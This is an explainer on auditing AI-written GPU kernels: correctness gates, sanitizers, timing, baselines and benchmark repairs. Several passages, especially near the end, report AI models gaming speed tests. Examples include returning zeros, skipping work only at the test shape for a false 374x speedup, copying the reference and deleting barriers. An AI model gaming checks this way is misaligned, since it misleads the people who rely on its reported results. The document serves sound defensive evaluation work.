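The kernels came from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of 8,920 examples for training AI systems to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based GPU language. Shah and Shrestha selected seven kinds of operation, such as softmax and matrix multiplication, and kept the kernels with a recorded speedup. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so they took the speedup as a sign that the original system had accepted the kernel. After they removed kernels that the gates couldn't test or that failed because of the software setup, 2,638 remained.

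Of these, 62.1% failed at least one requirement. Ten gates applied to the collection:

| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels tested |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinity appear where the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct on random and extreme values | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps an fp32 total when given fp16 data | 352 | 13.8% |
| Sums stay within the rounding bound | 351 | 13.7% |
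| Correct in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treats extremely small numbers as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Accurate on a row designed to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical output on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output stays on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

Some of these failures might be due to a strict tolerance, so Shah and Shrestha separately counted the kernels with a failure that can be detected without any tolerance, such as a missing NaN, an output that changes between runs, or a crash. They found 1,043 such kernels (39.5%).

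A copy of KernelBench's original check, run on the same kernels, accepted 1,487 that the verifier rejected and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. Of 31 disputed cases traced by hand, 16 were judged to be plainly broken, 8 to depend on the tolerance, and 7 to fall outside the scope of the audit. One kernel that the original check accepted, a matrix multiplication, got its fourfold speedup by returning the same memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

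Failure rates were lower in a second collection, 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive. Of these, 20.2% failed a requirement other than precision, mostly because they didn't work at other input shapes. Only one failed the test on random and extreme values. High failure rates in one collection may therefore not hold for another.

Shah and Shrestha also ran the verifier on seven of their own kernels. All seven passed, which they offer as evidence that the verifier is fair. This evidence is weak, because the gate for other shapes applied to only one kernel, and they had used six to set the tolerances. They did check the seventh kernel separately against an fp64 reference, and they published the verdict on every audited kernel so that others can repeat the tests.

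### Whether a replacement must reproduce NaN and infinity

The 39.5% figure depends heavily on the gate for NaN and infinity, which 868 of the 1,043 kernels failed. Of those 868, 54 also had another failure that can be detected without a tolerance, so dropping the gate lowers the count to 229, or 8.7% of the collection.

Floating-point arithmetic gives NaN for calculations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, and infinity for results too large to store. Most calculations that include a NaN produce another NaN, so an error early in a model usually spreads to the final output, where someone notices it. A kernel can accidentally stop a NaN from spreading. For example, CUDA's `fmaxf` function returns the larger of two numbers, but if one of them is NaN, it returns the other. A kernel that uses `fmaxf` to replace negative numbers with 0 will also replace NaN with 0, whereas PyTorch would return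 NaN.

Shah and Shrestha argue that this is a defect because each kernel is presented as a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. In their own work, for example, a NaN near step 250 of a training run led them to a parameter that had drifted out of range. If a kernel had turned the NaN into an ordinary number, training would have continued with corrupted values.

But they concede that the gate tests behaviour a kernel's author may never have intended to support. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of the benchmark, describes similar differences as "arguable correctness issues". A company that serves a finished model and checks its inputs for NaN beforehand might reasonably prefer the faster kernel. Errors with infinity are harder to dismiss. Attention commonly uses −∞ to make softmax ignore parts of a text, so a kernel that handles −∞ wrongly can give wrong answers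 in everyday use.

A kernel for training should normally reproduce PyTorch's behaviour, while for other uses it depends on what the specification requires. The 8.7% figure leaves out wrong values that only a comparison with a tolerance can detect, so it isn't an estimate of how many kernels are wrong if NaN doesn't matter. If only the NaN gate is dropped from the wider count, 42.9% of the kernels still fail at least one requirement.

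### What the tester has to choose

Whoever sets up the comparison decides which of these bugs it can find. The safest shapes to test are the ones the kernel will be used on, plus lengths of 1, 3 and 7 and lengths just above and below a power of two. Some kernels are fast because they handle only one shape. That is acceptable if the limit is in the specification and the kernel rejects other shapes instead of returning wrong numbers.

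The range of input values should vary too. KernelBench's newer version draws numbers from a normal distribution by default, but testers can choose other distributions, including some that produce only positive numbers. *KernelBench-Verified* tests kernels on distributions that the AI system can't see. Shah and Shrestha add zeros, values around a million and values around a millionth. The tester should also check the size of the reference's outputs, because if they are all smaller than the tolerance, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

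The tests should cover every number format that the kernel will receive. A kernel that is accurate in fp32 may lose precision in fp16, and the loss may appear only in long sums. In Shah and Shrestha's test, the error from keeping a running total in fp16 exceeded the threshold only for rows of 2,048 numbers or more, so a test on a row of 256 would have missed the problem.

Running the kernel several times on the same input can reveal results that depend on timing. But requiring every run to output identical bytes also rejects some kernels that many people would accept. For example, if threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, the last digits vary even though every result is within the rounding bound. A tester can instead require each run to pass the comparison with the reference. The tester can also keep the first output while making the second call, to see whether the kernel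 overwrites it.

Training also needs gradients, which measure how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. A kernel can produce correct outputs but wrong gradients, which will make the model learn badly. To check a gradient, the tester increases one input by a small amount, decreases it by the same amount, and compares the resulting change in the output with the change calculated from the kernel's gradient. Shah and Shrestha's verifier includes this test, but none of the 2,638 kernels computed gradients, so the audit did not measure how often AI-written kernels compute them incorrectly.

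## Finding memory and thread errors with sanitizers

Comparing outputs shows only whether the numbers in the output array are right. A kernel can get those numbers right and still read or write memory it shouldn't.

Suppose a program launches the softmax kernel shown earlier with 256 threads for a row of 100 numbers. The kernel never checks whether a thread has a number to work on, so the last 156 threads read past the end of the input and write past the end of the output. The first 100 outputs are still correct because each thread adds up only the first 100 slots, and the harness compares only those outputs. But the extra writes may land in another array, and the damage may appear much later in an unrelated part of the program.

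Uninitialised memory, which a program has reserved but not yet written, causes similar trouble because it holds whatever was there before. Wafer, a start-up that tests AI-written kernels, describes a kernel for AMD GPUs that used more shared memory than it was allowed and read whatever was at the extra addresses. The kernel had passed a comparison with a tolerance. Wafer caught the error by requiring identical outputs from repeated runs, since the leftover values kept changing. This method fails if the leftover values stay the same, so Wafer also clears PyTorch's cached memory between runs.

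A data race can go unnoticed if the threads happen to run in a harmless order on the test machine. Sanitizers are tools that monitor a program as it runs and report memory and thread errors, even when those errors don't change the output.

### The four tools in Compute Sanitizer

NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* manual describes four sanitizers that come with CUDA. They add instructions to the compiled kernel to record what each thread does. They work on any CUDA program without special preparation, but a compiler option adds line numbers to the reports. Each run uses one tool, so a full check takes four runs.

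**Memcheck** checks the address of every memory access and reports any that are outside reserved memory or misaligned, such as a four-byte number stored at an address that isn't a multiple of four. The report includes the kernel, the thread, the address and the size of the access. In the example above, it would normally report the threads that ran past the end of the row.

But memcheck can miss an overflow that lands in another valid array. CUDA may place two arrays directly next to each other, and by default memcheck accepts an access to either. With the `--padding` option, memcheck leaves a gap after each array and reports any access to the gap. The programmer can also compile the kernel with memcheck's checks built in, so that the tool can track which array each access was meant for.

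**Initcheck** reports reads of memory that has not been written to. In NVIDIA's example, a program is supposed to fill an array of four-byte numbers with zeros, but it gives the length as the count of numbers instead of bytes, so three quarters of the array stays uninitialised. If that part already contains zeros, the output is correct and only initcheck reveals the mistake. Initcheck checks the GPU's main memory by default, and shared memory on request. Another option lists reserved memory that the program never wrote to, which could help expose a kernel like the one that wrote only 0.3% of its output.

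**Synccheck** looks for misused barriers. A programmer might try to fix the 256-thread softmax kernel by putting its whole body, including the barrier, inside `if (t < n)`. If `n` is 100, threads 100 to 255 would then skip a barrier that every thread in the block is supposed to reach. This mistake can make a kernel hang. NVIDIA's example fails for the same reason, because it has 64 threads but only 48 numbers in its last piece of data. An input with a length that is a multiple of 64 would not trigger the error.

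**Racecheck** records reads and writes to shared memory and reports pairs that could happen in either order. NVIDIA calls these hazards and distinguishes three kinds:

- Read after write: one thread needs a value that another thread may not have written yet. This is the error in a softmax kernel without its barrier.
- Write after read: one thread may overwrite a value before another has read it. This could happen if the softmax kernel reused its scratchpad for a second row.
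- Write after write: two threads write to the same place, and the later one determines the result.

Racecheck, initcheck and synccheck don't look for invalid addresses, so testers should run memcheck first.

### The softmax kernel without its barrier

Delete the line `__syncthreads();` from the softmax kernel, and nothing makes a thread wait for the others before it starts adding. For the row 1, 2, 3, 4, the first two threads could run in this order:

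| Step | Thread 0 | Thread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 2.72 to slot 0 | |
| 2 | Adds slot 0 to its sum | |
| 3 | Adds slot 1 to its sum | |
| 4 | | Writes 7.39 to slot 1 |

In step 3, thread 0 reads slot 1 too early and gets its old value. If that value is zero and the other slots are ready in time, the thread's sum is 77.4 instead of 84.8, and the first output is 0.035 instead of 0.032. The error of 0.003 would pass KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01. If slot 1 still holds 7.39 from an earlier run on the same row, the output is exactly right.

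The threads don't usually run in this order, because the four share a warp and tend to write their slots together. Even on a row of 1,024 numbers, thread 0 adds 32 slots before it reaches one that belongs to another warp, which often gives that warp enough time to write its own.

Racecheck can detect a hazard even when the threads happen to run in the right order. In one of NVIDIA's sample reports, thread 35 wrote a value before thread 32 read it, so thread 32 got the correct value. Racecheck still reported a hazard because nothing in the code guaranteed that order.

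Another of NVIDIA's examples has almost the same bug as the softmax kernel. Each of 128 threads writes a four-byte number to shared memory, and thread 0 adds up the numbers without first waiting at a barrier. Racecheck reports 508 hazards, one for each byte written by the other 127 threads. It groups them into a single error that gives the lines where the write and the read occur.

The severity of the report depends on the length of the row. Racecheck may give only a warning for hazards within one warp, because older programs relied on automatic synchronisation that NVIDIA has since dropped. The broken softmax kernel would probably get a warning on a row of four numbers and an error on a row of 1,024. A harness that rejects only errors could therefore accept the kernel if it tests only short rows. NVIDIA advises programmers to fix such warnings too.

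The other three tools are much less useful here. Memcheck finds nothing because every address is valid, and synccheck has no barrier to check. Initcheck could report the early read if the tester set it to check shared memory, but only on a run where a thread read a slot before anything had been written to it.

AI systems may be especially likely to produce this bug when they optimise for speed, since deleting a barrier saves time. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) lists removing necessary synchronisation as a common way for AI-written kernels to exploit the check.

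### Running the tools automatically

All four tools slow the kernel down. NVIDIA's manual doesn't give a figure, but it warns that the slowdown can make a kernel run longer than the two seconds Windows allows by default. Adding memcheck's instructions to the kernel at compile time can make memcheck significantly faster, but the other three tools don't have this option.

It therefore makes sense to use sanitizers only on kernels that have already passed the comparison, and on small inputs. For the softmax kernel, a row of 33 numbers is enough to involve two warps. The speed test has to run separately, without the sanitizer.

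By default, Racecheck lets a kernel continue after it finds a hazard, and if the program then finishes normally, Compute Sanitizer returns exit code 0, which usually means success. An automatic harness that checks only the exit code would accept the kernel. The `--error-exitcode` option makes the tool return a different code when it finds an error.

The tools also need a lot of memory for their records. If they run out, they may skip a kernel and print a message that errors might go undetected. The harness has to look for this message, or it could treat an unchecked kernel as clean.

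PyTorch reserves GPU memory in large pieces and divides them among arrays itself, so memcheck may treat a whole piece as valid and miss an overflow from one array into the next. Setting `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1` makes PyTorch reserve memory for each array separately, so that memcheck can detect where each one ends.

### Errors that a clean report can miss

A sanitizer checks only what happens during the run. If the harness always gives the softmax kernel 256 numbers and 256 threads, no thread goes past the end of the row, and memcheck reports nothing. The awkward lengths that help reveal wrong outputs are useful here too.

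Racecheck covers only shared memory, so it can't find races in the GPU's main memory, where different blocks exchange data. *A Taxonomy of GPU Bugs* describes one such race, in which several blocks add to the same counter using `atomicAdd_block`. This operation is safe only among threads of the same block, so additions from different blocks can interfere with each other. The research tools iGUARD and ScoRD look for this kind of race while the kernel runs, but ScoRD needs special hardware.

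Newer GPUs can also copy data into shared memory in the background while the threads do other work. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that a barrier doesn't always stop a background copy from overwriting data that threads are still reading. The programmer also has to add a fence, an instruction that puts the threads' accesses and the copy in order. NVIDIA says racecheck can detect the opposite mistake, a thread using the data before the copy has finished. A clean report is therefore weaker evidence for kernels that rely heavily on background copies.

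Sanitizers can have bugs too. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list fixes to how racecheck and synccheck handled newer kinds of barriers. Fast kernels for recent GPUs often use these barriers, so keeping the tools up to date is worthwhile.

Even a perfect sanitizer would not show that a kernel computes the right function. The softmax kernel that fills its output with zeros uses only valid addresses, reads no uninitialised memory and has no races, so all four tools would pass it. Testers therefore have to compare outputs as well as run sanitizers.

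### Finding races without running the kernel

Static race detectors analyse a kernel's code without running it. They can cover many inputs at once, including ones no tester thought of. Tools that run the kernel, such as racecheck, are called dynamic.

Volta, the tool that Driscoll and colleagues built, works through the kernel one thread at a time, using symbols in place of the input numbers. It records which slots of shared memory each thread reads and writes, and clears this record when all the threads reach a barrier. For the softmax kernel without its barrier, it records that thread 0 reads slot 1, then finds that thread 1 writes to the same slot, and reports a race regardless of the values in the row.

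Volta finds every such race in the kernels it can handle, and each race it reports can really occur. But the number of threads, the array sizes and the addresses must be known in advance, and Volta doesn't support some of the newer asynchronous barriers. Driscoll and colleagues note that most earlier static tools supported only `__syncthreads()`, so they couldn't analyse AI kernels that synchronise threads within a warp.

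Chatterjee and colleagues describe a race that racecheck, a dynamic tool, didn't detect. GPT-4.1 wrote a kernel for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each thread processes four numbers, and the first thread of each block is supposed to help with any left over at the end. If the input length isn't a multiple of four, several blocks can write to the same place in the output. The kernel passed repeated tests despite this race.

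Chatterjee and colleagues use the case to show that dynamic tools miss races when the test input doesn't trigger them. But racecheck would probably have missed this race on any input, because the output array is in main memory.

The bug is also less serious than it sounds. There are at most three leftover numbers, and in the code as printed, each block starts a full block's length after the previous one. With 256 threads per block, the second block starts far beyond the end of the array and writes nothing. Blocks can collide only if they have one or two threads each, which would make the kernel very slow. Even then, they write the same correct value. A static tool that had to allow for every block size would reject the kernel, but a company that always used 256 threads could safely accept it.

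Static tools in general often reject code that is safe in practice or that they can't analyse. Chatterjee and colleagues' own system proved that up to 74% of the AI-written kernels for KernelBench's level 1 had no data races or invalid memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. The rest weren't necessarily faulty, since the underlying verifier can fail to prove a correct program safe. A company could reject those kernels or check them with sanitizers, which cover only the cases it runs.

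## Measuring whether a kernel is faster

A kernel can pass the output comparison and all the sanitizers and still be slower than the baseline, the code it would replace. To measure the speedup, a tester times both and divides the baseline's time by the kernel's, so an error in either time distorts the result. A speedup of 2 means the kernel takes half as long as the baseline, and 0.5 means it takes twice as long.

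### How to time a kernel

When a program launches a kernel, the processor carries on without waiting for the GPU. A clock that stops on the next line of the program therefore measures little more than the launch. In PyTorch, a tester can put two markers, called events, into the GPU's queue of work and read the time between them:

```python
scratch = torch.empty(64_000_000, device="cuda")  # 256 MB
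start = torch.cuda.Event(enable_timing=True)
end = torch.cuda.Event(enable_timing=True)
times = []
for run in range(110):
    scratch.zero_()              # push old data out of the cache
    start.record()
    kernel(x)
    end.record()
    torch.cuda.synchronize()     # wait for the GPU to finish
    if run >= 10:                # ignore ten warm-up runs
        times.append(start.elapsed_time(end))
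```

The first ten runs warm up the GPU. The first call may include compiling the kernel, and an idle GPU needs a moment to reach its normal clock speed.

The `scratch` array is larger than the GPU's cache, a small store of recently used data. Filling `scratch` with zeros pushes the kernel's input out of the cache, so each run has to fetch the input from main memory. Without this step, repeated runs on a small array would mostly measure the speed of the cache. *KernelBench-Verified* instead uses its warm-up runs to fill the cache. This choice makes little difference for arrays of several gigabytes. For smaller arrays, the test should match the kernel's real use. In a live model, the previous kernel has often just written the input, and some of it may still be in the cache.

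The tester should report the spread of the times as well as the average. A GPU's clock speed varies with temperature and power limits, so identical runs can take different times. *KernelBench-Verified* averages ten runs after three warm-up runs. That is enough to detect a twofold speedup, but detecting a 3% improvement requires more runs and a check of how much their times vary. Alternating runs of the baseline and the kernel also helps, because a change in clock speed then affects both.

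Choosing the fastest of many candidates biases the reported speed upward. Suppose 200 kernels are equally fast and each measurement has a random error of about 3%. The fastest of the 200 measurements will then be about 8% too fast on average. To avoid this, the tester can time the winner again and report only the new result.

Very short tasks also distort the measured speedup, because launching a kernel takes a few microseconds regardless of what the kernel does. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of KernelBench tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. PyTorch took 0.013 ms for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. If 0.005 ms of that was launch overhead, a kernel that did the actual work twice as fast would take 0.009 ms and show a speedup of 1.4 rather than 2. For version 0.1 of KernelBench, the lab resized the tasks on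 levels 1 and 2 to take between 1 and 15 ms, and ReLU now takes 6.97 ms.

### A speed limit that no kernel can beat

Some claimed speedups are physically impossible, and a tester can show this with a short calculation. An elementwise kernel, such as ReLU, handles each number in an array separately. For 2²⁸ numbers in fp32, it has to read 1.07 GB and write the same amount, for a total of 2.15 GB. The H100's main memory can transfer at most 3.35 TB per second, so the kernel needs at least 0.64 ms. A shorter measured time means the timing is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work.

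The GPU's arithmetic speed sets a second limit on how fast a kernel can run. In the Stanford lab's example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 takes about 137 billion operations. At the H100's peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, that takes 0.14 ms. Moving the data takes only 0.03 ms, so the limit here is the 0.14 ms of arithmetic. Real kernels lose some time to overhead, so the lab advises being suspicious even of a kernel that only just reaches the limit.

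The tester has to work out the limit from the task, not from the reference implementation. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix and performs 137 billion operations. A kernel can get the same answer with 17 million by multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by one number, so a very large speedup on this task can be real.

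The limit rules out only extreme claims. If PyTorch runs at 40% of the maximum speed, a false claim of a 2x speedup implies only 80% of the maximum, which is physically possible. For more modest claims, the choice of baseline matters more.

### Choosing a baseline that people use

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, where it launches a separate kernel for each operation. Its `torch.compile` function can merge operations and generate faster kernels automatically. A company that already uses `torch.compile` gains no speed from a kernel that beats only eager mode.

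The difference shows up in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025), the report on Sakana AI's kernel-writing system. The system's kernels were at least as fast as eager PyTorch on 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks, but at least as fast as `torch.compile` on only 149. On single operations, however, the median speedup was 1.13 over eager mode and 2.53 over `torch.compile`, so the compiled version was often slower than the eager one. The fair baseline is whichever version runs faster on the task.

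A speedup can also come from the number format. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply fp32 matrices in the less precise TF32 format, using circuits called Tensor Cores. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, this is up to eight times as fast and barely reduces the accuracy of trained neural networks. PyTorch users can turn it on for matrix multiplication with one line of code. If TF32 is off in the baseline, a kernel that uses it looks impressive even though the user could get the same gain by changing that setting.

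### Seven models against a stronger baseline

*KernelBench-Verified*, which researchers from Meta and Stanford published in July 2026, turned TF32 on for the baseline. It tested seven AI models on H200 GPUs, a newer version of the H100. Each model was given the standard KernelBench prompt and wrote five kernels per task without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted.

To count as correct, a kernel had to match the reference on four sets of inputs: the usual random numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The last three sets were hidden from the models. The researchers also removed three tasks whose correct output is always zero. One of them sets every positive number to 0 and later sets every negative number to 0. GPT-5.5 had exploited the constant output on all three tasks by returning zeros without doing the computation, for speedups of 34 to 235 times.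 No choice of inputs could have exposed this shortcut, because zero was the correct output.

| Model | Average speedup | Tasks with a correct kernel | Tasks where it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
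| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's average speedup had been 1.43. The averages are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out. They cover only the correct kernels.

Kernels with an average speedup below 1 can still be useful, because a company can keep PyTorch wherever it is faster. Suppose two operations take 1 ms each in PyTorch, and the AI's kernels have speedups of 2 and 0.4. The geometric mean is 0.89, but if the company uses the first kernel and keeps PyTorch for the second operation, the total time drops from 2 ms to 1.5 ms. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the tasks, sometimes by a lot. Its kernel for one version of GELU was 8.5 times as fast, because it did in one pass what the reference did with seven separate kernels.

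A faster kernel can also use more memory. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% raised peak GPU memory use. Its kernels saved memory on 82% of single operations but on only 36% of complete models. A company whose model barely fits on its GPUs might be unable to use a faster kernel that needs more memory.

*KernelBench-Verified* tested the models in May 2026, so its figures may already understate what the latest models can do.

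### How much of the fall came from the baseline

On level 2, where tasks combine several operations, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.67 to 0.88 when the baseline switched to TF32, and then to 0.85 with the hidden tests. The baseline change accounts for about 95% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for ratios. On level 1, the hidden tests reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17 and the new baseline reduced it further to 0.90, so the hidden tests account for more than a third of the fall.

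The split makes sense because TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions, which dominate level 2. Many level 1 tasks are simple functions such as ReLU, where TF32 makes no difference but a shortcut is easy to find. Across all seven models, the new baseline alone had a large effect on 53 of the 250 tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 29, and both affected 6.

The new baseline may be too harsh, however. On one level 2 task, GPT-5.5 left the matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library and merged the remaining steps into one kernel. Its version took almost five times as long as PyTorch's (a speedup of 0.21). *KernelBench-Verified* explains that merging those steps saved too little time to matter, but that would account for a small gain, not a large loss. A likelier explanation is that PyTorch's multiplication ran in TF32 while GPT-5.5's didn't. *KernelBench-Verified* acknowledges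 that the new baseline penalises models for handing multiplications to the library. If the TF32 explanation is right, a user could remove much of the penalty by using the same precision setting for both.

Results in bf16 also suggest that the models are better than the 0.88 implies. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default in bf16, so both PyTorch and the generated kernels benefit from them. GPT-5.5's average on level 2 was 1.63 in this format, although the share of tasks with a correct kernel fell from 99.0% to 84.5%.

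### The false 374-fold speedup

The largest speedup the harness reported in *KernelBench-Verified*, 374×, came from a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. The standard test uses only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU doesn't change. GPT-5.5 wrote the kernel from a prompt that included the code that generates these inputs. The kernel skips the computation when the array has the test's exact shape, 4,096 × 393,216, and runs a proper ReLU for any other shape.

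Testing more shapes exposes many other bugs but wouldn't expose this one, because the kernel gives correct answers at every shape except the one in the test. The tester has to keep that shape and change the values. The kernel failed when it was tested this way with negative inputs.

Checking against the speed limit would also have caught it. The array holds 1.6 billion numbers, so ReLU has to move 12.9 GB. The H200's memory transfers at most 4.8 TB per second, so this takes at least 2.7 ms. A kernel that did all the work could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second, but the Stanford lab timed PyTorch at 7 ms on the H100.

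A single false result like this can distort an average. If the other 99 tasks on a level have a speedup of 1, one speedup of 374 raises the arithmetic mean to 4.7. The geometric mean rises only to 1.06, which is a good reason to use it, but that 6% improvement still comes from a kernel that does nothing.

### Letting an agent keep trying

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same 250 tasks. The system, built at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, produced correct kernels for 98.8% of the tasks, with an average speedup of 2.60 times over eager PyTorch and 2.11 times over `torch.compile`. It beat `torch.compile` on 96.8% of the tasks. The abstract gives this rate as 100%, 100% and 92% for the three levels, but the results table gives 97%, 100% and 90%.

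The two studies measured different things:

| | *KernelBench-Verified* | CUDA Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Five, without feedback | Up to 200 turns, with errors, test results and timings |
| Baseline | Eager PyTorch with TF32 | Eager PyTorch and `torch.compile` |
| Test inputs | Four sets, three of them hidden | Five random inputs |
| Tolerance | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| GPU | H200 | H20 |
| Best average speedup | 0.88 | 2.60 and 2.11 |

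Feedback probably explains much of the gap. When Dai and colleagues trained a version of their model to write each kernel in one go, its average speedup was 0.89 over eager mode and 0.69 over `torch.compile`. General-purpose models also did well with feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a speedup of 1.99 over eager mode in the same agent setup, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.92. An engineer who asks once for a kernel should therefore expect a much smaller speedup than one who lets an agent test and revise it.

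Looser checks may explain some of the rest. In one case study, the agent switched on TF32 for matrix multiplications and convolutions. That is sensible for many models, but if the baseline ran without TF32, some of the speedup came from the number format. The tests used the usual random inputs, so shortcuts that depend on input values, like the ReLU one, could also have passed. Running CUDA Agent's kernels against the TF32 baseline and the hidden inputs would show how much of the 2.60 speedup remains.

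### Why a speed score invites exploits

CUDA Agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. This is possible because a harness can automatically calculate a speed score for thousands of kernels. But a kernel that interferes with the timing or skips required computation can show almost any speedup, including one beyond what the hardware allows. The more a training method or a search rewards high scores, the more it favours kernels with these false speedups.

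An early example shows how a scoring formula can reward cheating. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels over several turns. A wrong kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup. A genuine kernel at half of PyTorch's speed would score 0.8, while a copy of the PyTorch reference passed off as a kernel would score 1.3. A false speedup of 374 would score as much as hundreds of genuine kernels combined.

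Baronio and colleagues saw models copy the reference and exploit the harness. They added strict rules, such as accepting only code written in CUDA, and checked for exploits before scoring. Training raised the average speed of the best of 16 attempts per task from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's, with wrong kernels counted as 0. The average single attempt after training reached only 0.40, so most of the kernels were wrong or slow.

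Even a weak model can exploit the check. When Baronio and colleagues tried the same training on a much smaller model, it exploited the check instead of learning the task. It rarely wrote a working kernel, so attempts that didn't exploit the check received almost no reward.

Dai and colleagues train with a capped score. A wrong kernel gets −1, a correct one gets 1, one that is more than 5% faster than eager PyTorch gets 2, and one that also beats `torch.compile` by more than 5% gets 3. Copying the reference scores no higher than writing a genuine but slow kernel. The cap doesn't prevent exploits, since a kernel with a false 374-fold speedup can still get a 3, but that is no more than a kernel gets for a real 10% improvement over both baselines. Training on the raw speedup instead gave a final average speedup of 1.70 over eager mode, compared with 2.60 for the capped score.

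*CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes another system trained to write fast kernels, reports that the five random inputs used in earlier work were too few to show that a kernel is correct. Dai and colleagues also object that the system was trained on the same KernelBench tasks used to test it. A model can then learn the quirks of those tasks, which would raise its score without improving the kernels it writes for other work.

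### How researchers have repaired the tests

Sakana AI's system had no special training for speed, but it searched for the fastest kernels that passed the tests. The company's 2025 report gave a median speedup of 1.52 on the tasks where the system matched or beat PyTorch, and speedups of 50 or more on a few operations. Dai and colleagues cite a post on X whose author retimed one kernel with a claimed speedup of 150 and found that it was three times slower.

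Sakana's researchers later ran a newer version of the system on the 200 tasks of levels 1 and 2 (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13 on all tasks but only 1.49 after they excluded the flawed ones. They also published a stricter benchmark, which tests each kernel with several input settings and starting weights, measures the time in more than one way, and includes the gradient calculations needed for training.

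They also had language models check kernels for errors before running them on a GPU. These AI reviewers were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors and 73% on numerical ones, in sets of only 30 kernels. That accuracy is too low for accepting kernels, but the reviews only determined which candidates went on to the real tests.

Other repairs deal with the harness itself. The table lists the main weaknesses in general terms:

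| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| The GPU is still working when the clock stops | Wait for all of the GPU's queues before reading the clock, and check the output of the timed run |
| The kernel's code can change the clock or slow the baseline | Keep the clock and the baseline in separate processes |
| The output comes from an earlier run | Use new inputs and clear the output memory before each run |
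| The kernel calls an existing library | Block those calls, or credit the library for the speed |
| A shortcut works only on the test values | Test hidden values at the shape used for timing |

A benchmark should measure a kernel's correctness and speed in the same run where possible. If the runs are separate and the kernel can detect which one is in progress, it can compute the answer during the correctness test and skip the work during the timed run.

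*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes such defences in its specification. The harness accepts a time only if the kernel has produced a real output array with the expected structure, and it rejects a run if the code has tampered with the timing. The paper describes the defences in general terms but withholds exactly what triggers them.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a real language model. It measures how long the model takes to produce its first token (a word or piece of a word) and each later one, and checks whether the model's answers are still accurate. The programs that measure time and accuracy run in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. These measurements are close to what a company cares about, and a kernel that fakes its own timing won't make the whole service faster.

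Measuring the whole service is less sensitive than testing the kernel separately. If a kernel accounts for 2% of the running time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which random variation can easily hide. A small numerical error in the kernel might also leave the model's accuracy score unchanged. It is better to test the kernel separately first, then measure the service before and after installing it.

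### Whether repairs keep up with stronger models

The Stanford lab reports that after it patched the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. It recommends that people carefully inspect any kernel with a high score, even if it has passed every automatic check.

More recent evidence is mixed. *KernelBench-Verified* looked for exploits among 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the code of every kernel, and both flagged the same six. The researchers judged two of these legitimate because they were only specialised for the array sizes in the task, which left four exploits (0.9%). When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompts for those four tasks and asked for new kernels, the shortcuts disappeared.

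The 0.9% probably leaves out some wrong kernels. Claude alone flagged eight more, which *KernelBench-Verified* describes as incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance. Someone deciding whether to use a kernel has little reason to care whether the mistake was an exploit.

One of the four exploits is also less clear-cut. The task is to compute running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel stops when the product reaches exactly zero and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. This is correct unless NaN or infinity appears later in the row, because zero times any finite number is zero. The 4.3x speedup is still misleading. The test multiplies random numbers between 0 and 1, so the product becomes too small to store and rounds to zero after about 150 steps. The kernel would have far more work to do on numbers close to 1. Inputs for timing therefore need to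 resemble real data as much as inputs for checking correctness do.

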